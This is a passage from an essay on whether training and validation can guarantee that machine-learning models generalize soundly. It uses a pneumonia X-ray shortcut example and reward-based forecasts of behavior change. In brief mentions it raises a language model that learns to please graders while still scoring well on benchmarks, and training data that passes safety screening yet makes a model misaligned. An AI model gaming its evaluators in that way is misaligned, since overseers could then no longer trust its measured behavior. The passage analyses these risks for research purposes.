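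This gives developers something to control. In the arithmetic task, a model gains nothing over guessing by following the hints if they are right no more often than a random choice among the options. But the equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any training run, good or bad. It helps only with traits that someone has thought to score, and only on the kinds of prompts they chose for measuring them.

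A developer would also like a forecast before training starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines how common a behavior is beforehand with how much better than the alternatives it scores under the reward. In each batch, the training pushes the model toward a behavior in proportion to

$$\pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of responses that show it and $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage in reward. With equal advantages, a behavior in 30% of responses gets 30 times the push of one in 1%. The report's authors found that this combination predicted changes better than the starting frequency did by itself. Such forecasts could warn a developer that a harmless-looking model is likely to change for the worse, but a rare behavior that nobody has noticed has no known $\pi$ to put into the formula.

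In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI took a more direct approach, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations. Results improved on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks, which suggests that training on good behavior can generalize well beyond the training tasks. But the benchmarks test finished models, and a model that had learned to please graders might also do well on many of them.

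### Do guarantees only move the question?

One objection to all these methods is that they guarantee that the models they produce or certify will generalize only if certain assumptions hold. To know that a model is sound, a developer must therefore know that the assumptions hold, and validation does not seem able to show this. After the X-ray developer blacks out the corners, the checkpoints will score 94% whether or not another shortcut remains. The developer therefore cannot use validation to tell a sound pipeline from one with a hidden flaw, just as they could not use it to tell sound models from shortcut models.

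The objection is right that data alone can't provide the guarantee. To explain why, Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* divides a learning algorithm into two parts. The first is a general rule, such as Bayes's rule for updating probabilities, which may have a justification that applies in every field. The second is a set of assumptions about the particular subject, such as the probabilities a person starts with. Philosophers widely accept that no neutral starting point exists, so someone has to supply these assumptions.

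But some assumptions about a subject are easier to know than the conclusions they support. In an example Sterkenburg adapts from the philosopher John Norton, a chemist who finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form can infer that other samples will have it too, if there is good reason to believe that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. A thousand observations of a less uniform property might support a weaker conclusion. Spelda (2024), in *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?*, applies Norton's view to neural networks, arguing that a generalization's connection to facts about the subject justifies choosing it over the many others that fit the data.

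The X-ray developer can get facts of this kind from outside the validation set. Technicians can explain which patients go to which scanner, the manufacturer can say what each machine adds to a film, and medical research shows that pneumonia makes the lungs cloudy. These facts need supporting evidence too, and there is no agreed point at which to stop asking for more. Still, a developer who has the scanner's manual has better evidence than one who has only the 94% validation score.

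Assumptions can be still more secure when the developer has made them true. If the developer decided by coin toss which films would show marks, the marks have no systematic link with pneumonia in those films, and the developer knows this without examining them. If a hospital assigns patients to scanners at random, the same holds for every trace a scanner leaves, including traces that nobody has noticed. Random assignment therefore covers brightness, sharpness and anything else that depends on the scanner, while blacking out the corners removes only the marks. It does not remove the link between pneumonia and chest tubes, because doctors insert the tubes in patients who are ill.

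Validation can partly check the assumptions, so the claim that it cannot is also slightly too strong. In 2020 Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the center of each film in several collections used for Covid detection, which removed most of the lungs. Networks trained on the remaining images could still recognize which collection a film came from. The X-ray developer could likewise cover the lungs as well as the corners, train a network on the rest of each film, and validate it on other films covered in the same way. If the network diagnosed pneumonia much better than chance, the area outside the lungs would contain clues to the diagnosis. Those clues might be harmless, since bones can show a patient's age, but the developer could no longer assume that the marks were the only problem. If the network did no better than chance, the developer would have some evidence against other shortcuts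 outside the lungs, but none about a chest tube that crosses them.

Guarantees about training differ a good deal in how much they achieve. The claim that no other shortcut exists covers shortcuts the developer has failed to imagine, so even a long search can support it only indirectly. Hospital records can confirm that scanners were assigned at random, because that claim is about a single procedure. A guarantee based on random assignment can let a developer know that a particular group of shortcuts is absent, though it leaves others open.

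Developers of language models have less basis for such guarantees. They control the reward and the training tasks and can vary them deliberately, but nobody can randomize the trillions of words a model learns from or say in advance which properties of a text will matter. Filtering the data does not solve this problem. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.
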